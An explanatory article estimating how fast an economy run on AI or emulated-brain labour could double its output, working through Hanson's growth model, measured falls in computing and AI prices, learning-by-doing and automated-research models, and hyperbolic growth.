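# How fast an economy run on computer labour could double

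## Doubling times and economies that run on computer labour

The doubling time of an economy is the time its yearly output takes to double. For the world economy, this is now a little over twenty years. In a small body of work, economists and AI researchers have studied how short it could become if machines did nearly all the work that people do today, including making more machines. Their published answers range from a few years down to a week.

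Computer labour is the work of any machine that can take over a human's job. Some authors have AI systems and robots in mind, while others mean brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular human brains that behave as the originals would. Under the assumption of full automation, such machines can do every task that production requires. No economy is close to this now. The estimates all start from the idea that an economy that could manufacture its workers would no longer have to wait for them to grow up.

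### Doubling time and growth rate

Suppose a quantity grows at a steady continuous rate g, so that after t years it is exp(gt) times its starting size. It has doubled when exp(gt) = 2, which gives

doubling time = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g.

An economy growing at a continuous rate of 0.45 a year doubles in about 18 months. A statistical office would report its growth as 57% a year, because the additions made early in the year themselves grow before the year ends (exp(0.45) = 1.57). The two measures hardly differ at 3%, but they differ a good deal at the rates discussed for automated economies, so two authors who write "40% a year" may mean different rates. For a year-on-year rate r, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + r).

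| Doubling time | Continuous growth rate (per year) | Size after one year, if the start is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.035 | 1.035 |
| 2 years | 0.35 | 1.41 |
| 18 months | 0.46 | 1.59 |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 2 |
| 1 month | 8.3 | 4,096 |
| 1 week | 36 | about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |

Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor, so the factor increases very quickly in the last rows. These are rates, and the arithmetic doesn't show how long they could last. Doubling every week would multiply output about a million times in just twenty weeks.

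Economists who study the subject often use a threshold growth rate instead of a doubling time. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines "explosive growth" as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. At 30% a year, output doubles in about 2.6 years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, add that output must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a quick recovery from a crash does not count.

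### World growth today

On 4 December 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) projected world growth of 3.2% for 2026 and 3.3% for both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). At 3.2% a year, the world economy would double in 22 years. The International Monetary Fund's October figures, reported in The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), were 3.5% for 2025 and 3.1% for 2026, which imply doubling times of 20 and 23 years. At growth rates this low, a difference of 0.4 percentage points changes the doubling time by almost three years.

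Much of the literature uses a shorter doubling time. The economist Robin Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, puts the present one at about 15 years, or growth of 4.7% a year. World growth is now about a third slower than that, so estimates that multiply "the current rate" by some factor depend on which rate they start from. Income per person grows more slowly still. In the United States it has risen by about 2% a year for 150 years, according to *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, and at that pace it doubles every 35 years.

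Ordinary forecasts change these numbers little. The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively. Added in full to growth of 3.2%, that would shorten the doubling time from 22 years to between 19 and 21. Long-run forecasts are similar. Davidson cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average below 5% a year up to 2100. But the survey gave the experts no information about advanced AI or growth before 1900 and included no direct question about explosive growth, so their forecasts are for an economy in which people still do the work.

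### Why labour holds growth back

Growth models combine capital (machines, buildings, equipment), labour and technology to produce output. An economy adds to its capital by saving. If Y is yearly output, K the capital stock, s the share of output that goes into investment and δ the fraction of capital that wears out each year, then

dK/dt = sY − δK.

More capital raises output, and some of that output can be invested in more capital. In the standard models, labour has no such feedback. Davidson looked at several papers that project world output to 2100 and found that they all took the size of the workforce from outside the model, often from United Nations population projections. Raising and training a worker takes about two decades, so saving more this year does not produce more adults next year.

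In earlier centuries, higher output fed more people, who in turn produced more output. On Davidson's account, this loop broke around 1880 with the demographic transition, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose. Higher output still led to more capital, but no longer to more labour.

Labour is also by far the largest input. Hanson points out that about two-thirds of all income in rich countries goes directly to wages, while farming, mining, energy, transport and construction each make up only a small percentage of economic activity. Even a huge improvement in one of those industries would therefore raise total output only a little, whereas a cheap replacement for human work would affect almost every industry at once.

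What happens when capital grows and labour does not is a matter of diminishing returns. Davidson's picture is of a factory that keeps adding machines for a fixed number of workers. Before long every worker has their hands full, and further machines add very little. Erdil and Besiroglu write the relation in a form that economists commonly use,

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3,

where L is the number of workers and A the level of technology. Each exponent is a product share, roughly the share of output that goes to the owners of that input. Doubling capital alone multiplies output by 2^0.3, or 1.23. Doubling capital and labour together doubles it.

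### A workforce that the economy can build

A small example shows the difference. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, machinery worth 300 and output of 100 a year. It invests 20 a year, its technology doesn't change, and we assume for now that its machinery doesn't wear out.

With the workforce fixed at 100, the first year's investment adds 6.7% to the machinery but only 2% to output. After 13 years the machinery has doubled and output is up by 23%. Output takes 87 years to double, by which time the economy has ten times as much machinery as it began with, and the next doubling takes another 436 years. If a twentieth of the machinery wore out every year, growth would stop when output was 13% above its starting level, because replacing worn machines would then use up all of the economy's savings.

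Suppose the same economy can also buy artificial workers, each as good as a human, at a price of 0.1, a tenth of what a worker produces in a year. One such worker with the usual 3 units of machinery costs 3.1 and adds 1 to yearly output. The first year's 20 units of investment pay for about 6.5 equipped workers, so workers, machinery and output all grow by 6.5%. The next year's investment is 6.5% larger and buys 6.5% more workers and machinery, so growth stays at the same rate and output doubles about every 11 years.

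That is steady growth, but hardly explosive, and wear of 5% a year would cancel most of it. When workers can be manufactured, diminishing returns no longer slow growth, but its speed still depends on how much the economy invests and what an equipped worker costs. Hanson's estimate of this effect alone is similarly modest. He guesses that making and retiring machine workers as needed could double or quadruple growth rates, which would shorten his 15-year doubling time to between four and eight years. His shorter doubling times depend on further causes, above all the falling price of computers.

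Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that a reproducible workforce could produce much faster growth without any technical progress. They put the cost of an artificial worker at about $15,000, based on the price of machine-learning hardware and an estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. In their model, growth exceeds 30% a year as long as the cost per worker is no more than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the savings rate. At $15,000 per worker, a savings rate of 20% is enough, and Western countries have saved that much in the past.

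The small economy above also saves 20%, but it grew by only 6.5%. The gap comes from the mix of inputs. Artificial workers are so cheap compared with machinery that the economy grows faster if it buys a great many of them for every machine. Growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes into workers. The economy then settles at a continuous growth rate of 0.39 a year and doubles every 21 months, with about 70 workers sharing the machinery that one worker uses today. The formula permits this because its elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, is exactly one. With an elasticity below one, the scarce machinery would hold output back. Seventy programs on a server may not need much more equipment than one, but seventy robots would need more than one lathe. The $15,000 also covers only computing and electricity, not a robot's body.

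### Output, machines, computing and workers

When writers say an automated economy would "double", some mean its output, while others mean its number of machines, its computing capacity or its number of artificial workers. These can grow at very different rates.

In the example with a fixed workforce, the machinery doubled while output rose by less than a quarter. Output can also grow faster than the number of machines. *The Industrial Explosion*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, describes a first stage in which AI systems direct human manual workers. In this stage, more productive workers (about 2 times), better-run organisations (about 3 times) and more people in manual jobs (about 2 times) together multiply physical output roughly tenfold within a few years. That is more than three doublings of output before robots take over the manual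 work. For the later stages, Forethought switches to a "robot doubling time", the time it takes the number of robots to double, and does not give a doubling time for output.

The number of artificial workers equals the computing stock divided by the computing each worker needs, which falls as software improves. Forethought estimates that the calculations a dollar buys on AI chips double about every two years, and that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or faster. At those rates, a fixed budget would buy twice as many artificial workers every eight months. By the same estimates, robot technology improves more slowly, doubling in efficiency every one to four years. An economy could therefore have far more artificial minds than machines for them to operate.

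Recent figures for the American AI industry show how widely such measures can differ even within one sector. FeedBagel's *Measuring the AI Economy*, an aggregator's summary of a study, gives annual growth in 2024 and 2025 of over 140% for spending on AI computing, over 200% for raw computing capacity and over 2,000% for AI output adjusted for quality. These rates correspond to doubling times of under ten, eight and three months respectively. The last figure is the least certain because it depends heavily on how the study values better answers from a model. Over the same period, world output was growing at a rate that would double it in about twenty years.

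An economy can grow slowly even when one of its sectors grows fast, if that sector starts small. If an automated sector makes up 1% of world output and doubles every year while the rest grows at 3.2%, total growth in the first year is only 4.2%. The automated sector overtakes the rest after about seven years, and from then on the whole economy's doubling time is close to the sector's.

Even within the machine stock, some parts may grow more slowly than others. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, suggests that production of the most advanced chips could be the hardest part of physical capital to double in a year, though probably not hard enough to prevent fast growth. A reply distinguishes between growth starting from today's equipment and growth with today's technology once the mix of equipment is the best one for expansion. The second can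 be much faster, and the post is about the second.

### Three kinds of estimate

Published doubling times come from growth models driven by the falling price of computers, from calculations of how long machines take to reproduce themselves, and from extrapolation of the earlier shifts from foraging to farming to industry. The growth models give a doubling time of about two years. Erdil and Besiroglu summarise Hanson's 2001 model as a rise in growth from 4.3% a year to on the order of 40%. Calculations of machine reproduction give about one year with present physical technology. Forethought estimates that the stock of machines would copy itself about once a year, AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* puts the doubling time of physical output at roughly the same, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives growth rates of 0.63 to 0.68 a year, or a doubling in 12 to 13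 months. Extrapolation from history gives the shortest doubling times, a week to a month according to Hanson.

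## Growth set by the falling price of computers

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) extends a standard growth model to include workers that run on computers. With numbers Hanson chose to be conservative, world output in the model goes from doubling every 16 years to doubling every 18 months. The speed-up depends on the long-standing trend of computers getting cheaper much faster than other goods, and when most workers are computers, workers get cheaper at that rate too.

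### The production and spending equations

Hanson writes yearly output as

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ.

L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories, roads and people's education. A is the general level of technology. The exponents are product shares, but here they add up to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output.

Labour has two parts,

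L = H + U,

where H is the number of human workers and U the number of machine workers. A machine worker replaces a person one for one. An ordinary computer replaces nobody and makes the people who use it more productive.

The economy can consume its output or invest it:

Y = C + K′ + P × (M′ + U′).

C is consumption, and a prime marks the yearly change in a quantity. A unit of ordinary capital always costs one unit of output. A unit of computing, whether used as an ordinary computer or as a machine worker, costs P, which falls over time.

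Three growth rates come from outside the model: a for technology, h for the human population and p for the price of computers. Computers get cheaper, so p is negative. If the price halves every two years, p is −0.347 a year.

### What a computer has to earn

Suppose an investor can buy a computer today or wait a little. Waiting saves the interest on the purchase price, and it also means paying less, because the price is falling. Buying today therefore makes sense only if the computer's yearly product is at least

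(I − p) × P,

where I is the interest rate. At 5% interest and with prices halving every two years, a machine that costs $100,000 must add almost $40,000 a year to output. A building of the same cost, whose price stays steady, needs to add only $5,000.

This condition also determines when machine workers appear. As long as a machine worker would have to earn more than a person's wage, nobody builds one, and wages rise with output per person. But the required earnings fall along with P until they meet the wage. Investors then build machine workers, and competition ties human wages to what a machine worker has to earn. With a constant interest rate, wages and required earnings both halve every two years.

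Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applies a similar test to today's models. It measures the longest task a model is more likely than not to succeed at when spending is capped at between a quarter and a thirty-second of what a person would cost.

### From 16 years to 18 months

Hanson derives the growth rate from the marginal products of the inputs (what one more unit of each would add to output). A shorter derivation of the same rate starts from the fact that, when the interest rate is constant, the value of each kind of capital stays in a fixed proportion to output. Ordinary capital therefore grows at the economy's rate, g. The total value of computers also grows at g, but each computer gets cheaper, so their number grows faster, at g − p, where p is the (negative) growth rate of their price.

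The growth of output is the growth of technology plus the growth of each input times its exponent:

g = a + α × (growth of L) + β × g + γ × (g − p).

Before there are machine workers, labour grows at the population's rate h. Afterwards nearly all labour is machines, whose number grows at g − p like that of other computers. One formula covers both cases:

g = (a + α̃h − γ̃p) / (1 − β − γ̃).

Automation moves labour's whole share, α, from α̃ to γ̃, so α̃ falls from α to 0 and γ̃ rises from γ to α + γ. In the numerator, that share now multiplies the fast fall in computer prices instead of slow population growth. The denominator also shrinks, which raises growth further.

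In Hanson's example α is 0.25, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.02. The population grows by 1.5% a year and technology by 1%, and computer prices halve every two years. Before automation,

g = (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / 0.48 = 0.043,

and output doubles every 16 years. After automation,

g = (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / 0.23 = 0.45,

and it doubles every 18 months. The 0.25 for labour looks low, since about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages. But Hanson counts education and skill as part of K, which leaves only raw labour in L.

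### Why output can grow faster than computer prices fall

Output grows at 0.45 a year in this example, while computer prices fall at only 0.347. The difference comes from reinvestment. Cheaper computers add 0.27 × 0.347 = 0.094 to growth directly, and better technology adds 0.01, for a total of 0.104. The extra output then pays for more capital of every kind. Each additional 1% of output leads to 1% more capital and 1% more computers, which together raise output by another 0.77% and so fund further investment. Over all rounds, reinvestment multiplies the initial 0.104 by 1/0.23, or about 4.3, which gives the growth rate of 0.45.

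Each halving of computer prices leads to 0.27/0.23 = 1.17 doublings of output, so the doubling time of output closely follows the halving time of prices. With Hanson's other numbers unchanged, output doubles every 26 months if prices halve every three years, every 10 months if they halve every year, and every 5 months if they halve every six months.

The machine workforce grows faster than output, at 0.80 a year, and doubles about every ten months. If machines count as workers, output per worker therefore halves every two years. Hanson compares this to the economics of Malthus, in which population growth keeps incomes down. People who live on wages would become poor, but those who own a constant fraction of the capital would have incomes that grow as fast as the economy.

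If computer prices stopped falling in Hanson's example, growth after automation would be only 0.01/0.23 = 4.3% a year, about the same as before. Erdil and Besiroglu's model produces growth of more than 30% a year without any fall in prices, because doubling all inputs doubles output. In Hanson's example, doubling all inputs raises output by only 71%, so building more of everything brings diminishing returns, and only cheaper computers or better technology can keep growth going.

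### Human jobs and larger product shares

In one of several variations on this model, Hanson lets people keep a share of 0.05 after automation, because some customers may pay extra to have a real person serve them. This raises the doubling time from 18 to 27 months. Wages can then rise with output again, because people still sell something that no machine can supply. Jobs that stay human because machines do them badly could slow growth much more, since other inputs may not make up for them.

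He also lets people choose how many hours they work. They work less once wages become negligible, but by then human labour hardly matters to output.

The product shares have a larger effect. Hanson raises all of them by 20% and lowers technology's growth so that the economy's growth before automation stays the same. The shares then add up to 0.92 instead of 0.77, the denominator after automation shrinks from 0.23 to 0.076, and the doubling time drops below six months. Computer prices fall no faster, so the whole change comes from how much extra output the economy gets when it expands all its inputs together. This makes the estimate of 18 months much less certain than the formula makes it appear.

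### When computers take over jobs one by one

In the simple model, computers stay confined to a small part of the economy until they suddenly become able to do every job. Hanson's second version makes the change gradual. It ranks jobs by people's advantage over computers. Computers do the fraction b of jobs where that advantage is smallest, and people do the rest. Each job adds to the value of the others, so a computer in one job makes people in other jobs more productive. As computers get cheaper, b rises. In a later IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson compares this to a rising sea that floods the lower ground first.

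The shares of output now change smoothly. If ρ is the combined share of labour and computers, and b is the fraction of it that goes to computers, then computers receive ρb and people receive ρ(1 − b). Growth speeds up as b rises.

Hanson's growth equation for this version has two extra terms. The first raises growth because newly automated jobs need additional computers. The second lowers growth while people's advantage in the border job is rising quickly, but it looks like a mistake, because deriving the growth rate directly from the production equation doesn't produce it. At the border, a person and a computer do the same work for the same cost, so automating that job has no immediate effect on output.

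Computers can take over jobs quickly. In Hanson's example, their share of jobs rises from 25% to 75%, and people's relative advantage is assumed to be three times as large at the end of that range as at the start. To offset that greater advantage, human wages must triple relative to the cost of computer labour. But the same number of people now crowd into a third as many jobs, which lowers their wages to a third of what they would otherwise be, so output per person divided by the computer price must rise ninefold. If computer prices halve every two years, they fall to a quarter of their starting level in four years. Output per person must then grow by a factor of 2.25 over the same period, or 22% a year, to make up the rest.

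Hanson assumes the 22%, but it fits his model fairly well. With the product shares from his first example and without the doubtful term, output grows at a rate of about 0.25 a year when computers have taken over half of all jobs.

The four-year estimate depends much more on how similar the jobs are than on how fast output per person grows. If output per person grew by only 2% a year, the change would take six years. If people's advantage rose a hundredfold over the same range of jobs, it would take over ten years even with 22% growth. Hanson expects small differences between jobs if the machines are brain emulations, because an emulation should be good and bad at roughly the same things as a person. Today's AI systems have much more uneven abilities, so a slower takeover of jobs seems more likely with them.

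### Hardware, software and robot bodies

A third version separates hardware from software. People do a job with labour and education, while machines do it with hardware and software. Software costs as much as ordinary capital, and only hardware gets cheaper quickly. The growth formula has the same form, but β now includes software's share.

The assumption about software is cautious. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson points out that copying a trained machine mind would cost very little. Suppose half of K's 0.5 share in his first example is education and skill, and machines replace that half with something whose price falls as fast as that of hardware. Then γ̃ rises to 0.52, β falls to 0.25, and output doubles every 10 months.

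Robot bodies would slow growth. If half of the labour share goes to bodies that don't get cheaper, γ̃ is 0.145 and β is 0.625, which gives a doubling time of 32 months. This still assumes that the economy can use more computing in place of some bodies. If every machine worker needs one body, the body eventually makes up almost all of the worker's cost, however cheap its computer becomes. Growth then falls to about 7% a year, and output doubles only every nine years. For manual work, the price of robots therefore matters more than the price of computers. If robots doubled in efficiency every one to four years, as Forethought estimates, growth would not slow this much, but the technology has a short record on which to base an estimate.

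### How fast prices are falling now

Hanson's rate, with computer prices halving every two years, was slower than the historical average. Figures in Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) imply that the price of computing halved about every 19 months. Their computing data stop in 2001, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*.

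For AI chips, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate of 30% a year from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. The paper treats this as a 30% annual fall in the cost of a given amount of computing, which would halve the cost every 23 months. But the title of the Epoch page gives 30% as the yearly improvement in performance per dollar, which would halve the cost every 32 months. Either way, hardware prices alone give doubling times close to Hanson's 18 to 24 months.

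Counting calculations may understate how much chips have improved. An entry in Epoch AI's *Publications* from November 2026 reports that the capacity of AI chips to run agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks, grew 4.6 times in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The difference comes from factors such as memory and the links between chips. These figures cover only one year, so they are weak evidence about the long-run trend.

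AI models also need less computing for the same result than they did a year ago. Gundlach and colleagues measured this by tracking the cost of reaching a given benchmark score from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated the cost by multiplying the number of tokens (pieces of text) each model used by the lowest price available per token. On questions in advanced science and mathematics, the cost fell by a factor of five to ten a year. The average fall was similar on programming problems, but there were too few data to rule out no fall at all.

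To separate better algorithms from shrinking profit margins, the researchers then looked only at models that anyone can download and run, since competition keeps the margins on these low. The cost of reaching a given score on the science questions fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, they attributed a factor of 3.2 a year to algorithms, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this figure half the weight in its own estimate of efficiency gains and divides the other half among three other measures.

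Two studies from 2026 give very different estimates of how fast prices as a whole have fallen. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report written with Luke Emberson, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. This cost has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that the list price of a token for models of equal ability fell by only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval: 10% to 59%).

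Much of the gap comes from what the studies measure. Roodman follows the cheapest model at each level, while Zhu averages over the whole market and weights every listing equally, regardless of use. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, Zhu found that prices fell much faster, by a factor of about 7 a year unweighted and over 20 when weighted by use. The price per task also depends on how many tokens a model needs, which varies between models. Zhu tried to measure prices per completed task, but couldn't tell from the data whether they had fallen. The data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of cheapest options, so they can't be used to test Epoch's result either.

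The table puts the measured rates into Hanson's formula and leaves his other numbers as they were.

| Measure | Yearly fall in price, as a factor | Halving time of the price | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's assumption | 1.4 | 24 months | 18 months |
| Computing on AI chips | 1.3 to 1.4 | 23 to 32 months | 18 to 24 months |
| Price per token at equal ability (Zhu) | 1.7 | 16 months | 13 months |
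| Algorithms alone (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3.2 | 7 months | 6 months |
| Hardware and algorithms together (Gundlach and colleagues) | 4.6 | 5 months | 4 to 5 months |
| Cheapest way to a given score (Roodman) | 13 | 3 months | under 3 months |

### Which price belongs in the formula

For a machine worker, P is the cost of enough computing to do one person's work. Cheaper chips and programs that need fewer calculations both lower P, so the figure for hardware and algorithms together is the closest fit for Hanson's formula. That figure is based on the price of using an AI model rather than the price of buying a machine, but in Hanson's model the two prices fall at the same rate as long as interest rates and profit margins stay constant.

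The Epoch figure of 13 times a year is probably too high for this purpose, because prices fall fastest when an ability is new. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the Epoch study found that prices fell about 66% a quarter at first, slowing to 32% after two years. Epoch suggests that sellers can charge more for a new ability until competitors catch up. An economy full of machine workers would keep buying roughly the same ability for years, so the later rate is more relevant. A fall of 32% a quarter compounds to a factor of 4.7 a year, close to the 4.6 that Gundlach and colleagues found for downloadable models. The benchmarks and periods differ, so the match may be partly luck.

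A larger problem is that these numbers measure how fast the price of an exam score falls, and a person's job takes more than answering exam questions. Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would make the price of a score fall faster than the price of useful work. No one yet sells a machine that can do every human job, so there are no past prices to measure.

The first such machines could be expensive. Gundlach and colleagues report that while the cost of reaching a fixed score fell, the cost of running the best available model on the same tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models are larger and produce longer chains of reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that newer training methods mainly help models use longer outputs, which would permanently raise users' running costs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*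 (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability still falls fast and that there is little data on the new training methods. In Hanson's model, high starting costs delay the arrival of machine workers but don't change the growth rate that follows.

The fastest price falls must apply to only a small part of present computer use. If all computers, with their 2% share of output, were getting 4.6 times cheaper every year, Hanson's formula would give growth of 9% a year even before automation, but the world economy grows by about 3%. We don't yet know whether such fast price falls would carry over to a whole workforce.

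### How long prices can keep falling

The formula describes steady growth, which requires computer prices to keep falling at the same rate, but it can also give a rough estimate of the growth from a limited fall. If machine workers became a thousand times cheaper after automation and then stayed at that price, the price fall would double output about 12 times. A faster fall would mainly shorten this boom, which would last 20 years at Hanson's rate and four and a half if prices fell by a factor of 4.6 each year.

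Some of the recent price falls come from sources that will run out. Competition can reduce profit margins only to zero. Developers also spend more on training to make models cheaper to run, either by training a small model for longer or by having it learn from a larger one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in running a model takes 10 to 100 times as much computing in training. Continued price falls from this source therefore need ever larger training budgets.

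Recent progress has also been uneven. Two months in 2025 account for half of the whole fall in Zhu's index, because strong, cheap new models came on the market in those months. The index didn't fall at all between January and July 2026. Seven months are too short to show that the trend has ended, but the pause is a reason not to assume that the rates of 2024 and 2025 will continue for a decade.

### Where the model is too optimistic or too cautious

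Hanson assumes that factories, computers and machine workers can start work as soon as someone pays for them, and that they never wear out. Neither assumption affects the model's long-run growth rate, which depends only on technology, prices and shares. But wear and delays would lower the level of output and postpone automation. If computers wore out at 20% a year, the $100,000 machine worker would have to earn about $60,000 a year instead of $40,000. At a given wage, investors would wait about 14 months longer, until the price had fallen by another third. Long construction times matter more in models where growth comes from reproducing machines, although Erdil and Besiroglu found only a small effect in theirs.

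Saving is a more serious difficulty. Hanson gives no savings rate, but his equations imply one if people value consumption in the standard way he mentions as an example. With a discount rate of 2% a year, investment, including spending on education, takes 36% of output before automation. After automation it takes 74%, and the interest rate is 47% a year. No ordinary economy saves that much, though people might well do so at such returns.

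With a lower savings rate, the economy would still approach growth of 45% a year, but more slowly. If the share of output that goes into ordinary capital stayed the same, output would first have to grow about tenfold relative to that capital, which would take several years. Much of the boom could pass before the economy reached Hanson's growth rate, particularly if computer prices stopped falling in the meantime.

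The model also assumes that prices fall on schedule no matter how many computers people buy. In the model, the number of computers grows by a factor of 2.2 a year after automation. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has recently grown even faster, by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024 (Epoch AI, 2026). But this growth started from a small base, and demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. If investors tried to replace the world's workforce within a few years, shortages could prevent the fall in prices that the model assumes.

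Other assumptions make the estimated growth rate too low. The most important is that doubling all inputs raises output by only 71%. Hanson chose diminishing returns so that growth would stay steady instead of speeding up without end, and he notes that growth theory often favours constant or increasing returns. As the sum of the product shares approaches one, the growth rate in his formula rises without limit. Growth is then limited by how much the economy saves and how long machines take to build, neither of which appears in the formula.

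Hanson also leaves out new kinds of jobs that machine workers might make possible. He keeps technical progress at its old pace even when the economy grows ten times as fast, although a larger economy would have more researchers, more computers and more production experience. When he lets technology improve with production experience, growth becomes much faster, and with slightly different parameter values it has no steady rate.

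## Growth that speeds up its own technology

When technology improves with production experience (learning by doing), a small shift of work from people to computers can greatly change the growth rate. Hanson calculates this effect for the extreme case in which all technical progress comes from experience.

### Learning by doing

In this version, general technology A improves as the economy's total past output grows, and the computer price P falls as total past computer use grows. The exponents φ and ψ set the strength of these two effects. Hanson uses φ = 0.23 and ψ = 0.89, so technology improves by 17% each time total past output doubles, and computers get 46% cheaper each time their total past use doubles.

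When growth is steady, past totals grow at the same rate as current amounts. If output grows at rate g, technology therefore improves at φg. The computer price falls at a rate q, which is ψ times the growth rate of the number of computers. As in the basic model, that number grows faster than output, at g + q. So

q = ψ × (g + q), which gives q = ψg / (1 − ψ).

With ψ = 0.89, prices fall about eight times as fast as output grows. Putting both rates into the growth formula of the basic model gives

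g = α̃h / (1 − β − φ − γ̃ / (1 − ψ)),

where α̃ and γ̃ are again the shares of people and computers.

Hanson gets the same result, but his paper prints an intermediate step that doesn't lead to it. In that step, prices fall at ψ times the growth rate of output instead of ψ times the growth rate of computers. At growth of 4.3% a year, computers would then get less than 4% cheaper each year, although he chose ψ to make their price halve every two years.

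At the start, people have a share of 0.25 and computers 0.02. The bottom of the fraction is 1 − 0.5 − 0.23 − 0.18 = 0.09, and output doubles every 16 years. If computers take over just 0.009 of the human share, leaving 0.241, the doubling time drops to 13 months. (This figure was calculated from exponents with more decimal places; the rounded ones give almost 15 months.) At a human share of 0.24, the bottom of the fraction is negative, so growth has no steady rate and keeps getting faster. If prices instead fall on schedule, the same cut to 0.241 only lowers the doubling time to 14 years.

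The jump happens because the economy starts close to a threshold. At first, each additional 1% of output leads to a further 0.91% through more capital, better technology and cheaper computers. At a human share of 0.241 the further gain is 0.994%, and at 0.24 it is 1.003%. When the further gain is below 1%, each round of gains is smaller than the one before and the total is finite, but when it is above 1%, the rounds keep getting larger.

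The economy would approach the 13-month doubling time very slowly. If the human share stayed at 0.241 and interest rates didn't change, the growth rate in these equations would take most of a century to double, because experience would at first build up hardly faster than before. Growth would pick up much sooner if the human share kept falling.

The threshold is so close partly because Hanson sets φ and ψ as if experience explained all past progress. If experience explained only half of each trend, and the other half would have come with time regardless of experience, the cut to 0.241 would shorten the doubling time from 16 years to 13. Steady growth would break down only once the human share fell below about 0.06. Under this assumption, nearly complete automation still leads to accelerating growth, but the first small steps towards it make little difference.

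### Researchers that the economy can build

Many growth models attribute technical progress to research instead of production experience. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use a standard form of this idea, which we can write as

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−θ),

where R is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ measures how much a larger research staff speeds up progress. It is usually below one, because researchers can't divide all their work among more people. The exponent θ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

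Long-run growth depends on the ratio r = λ/θ, the returns to research, which is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated r at about one third for the American economy, so each doubling of technology requires eight times as much research effort as the one before. If the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, technology improves by 1% a year.

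This fits the twentieth century well, when the number of researchers grew exponentially and income per person grew at a constant rate. It also means that progress slows if the number of researchers stops growing, so Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible this century, though he also thinks much faster growth is possible.

If an economy can manufacture its researchers, better technology raises output, some of that output pays for more artificial researchers, and they improve technology further. Let e be the percentage by which research effort rises for each 1% improvement in technology. Growth accelerates if r × e is greater than one. The value of e depends on which work machines can do.

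| Work that machines can do | e | r × e, with r = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither research nor production | 0 | 0 |
| Research only | 1 | 0.33 |
| Research and production, with 5% of output going to natural resources | 20 | 6.7 |

In the second row, people still limit production, so output rises only in step with technology, and research effort rises with output. In the third row, extra output can also be used to build more of nearly everything that production needs. If b is the combined product share of the inputs that the economy can build, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1/(1 − b) per cent, or 20% if b is 0.95.

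The condition r × e > 1 then becomes r + b > 1, the form Erdil and Besiroglu derive. With Bloom and colleagues' estimate of r, growth accelerates if b is above 0.68. Capital's share is only about a third, so b is well below this today. But if machines could do all work, b would also include labour's share and be far above the threshold.

Automating research alone has a weaker long-run effect. Trammell and Korinek calculate that technology would then grow at half the growth rate of the human population, instead of a third. Technological growth could still get a large temporary boost. They estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million artificial researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing capacity of the Nvidia chips in use has doubled about every ten months. The boost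 could become permanent if the artificial researchers worked out how to automate production.

The estimate of one third for r may be too low for artificial researchers. The average ability of human researchers has probably fallen as more people have gone into research, but a company can copy its best AI system any number of times. Ekerdt and Wu, cited by Trammell and Korinek, find that correcting for this decline raises the estimate to about 0.6. In semiconductors, efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the research workforce, which would make r about 5 if other industries contributed nothing to that progress.

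### Doublings that get shorter

Suppose an economy's output doubles in the first year, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The doublings take 1 year, 0.8 years, 0.64 years and so on. There are infinitely many of them, but together they last only

1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 years.

| Doubling | How long it takes | Years since the start | Output, if the start is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
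| 1st | 1 year | 1.00 | 2 |
| 2nd | 10 months | 1.80 | 4 |
| 5th | 5 months | 3.36 | 32 |
| 10th | 7 weeks | 4.46 | 1,024 |
| 20th | 5 days | 4.94 | about a million |
| 30th | 14 hours | 4.99 | about a billion |

Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. How soon it reaches infinity depends strongly on how much shorter each doubling is than the last. If each took 5% less time than the one before, the total time would be 20 years instead of five.

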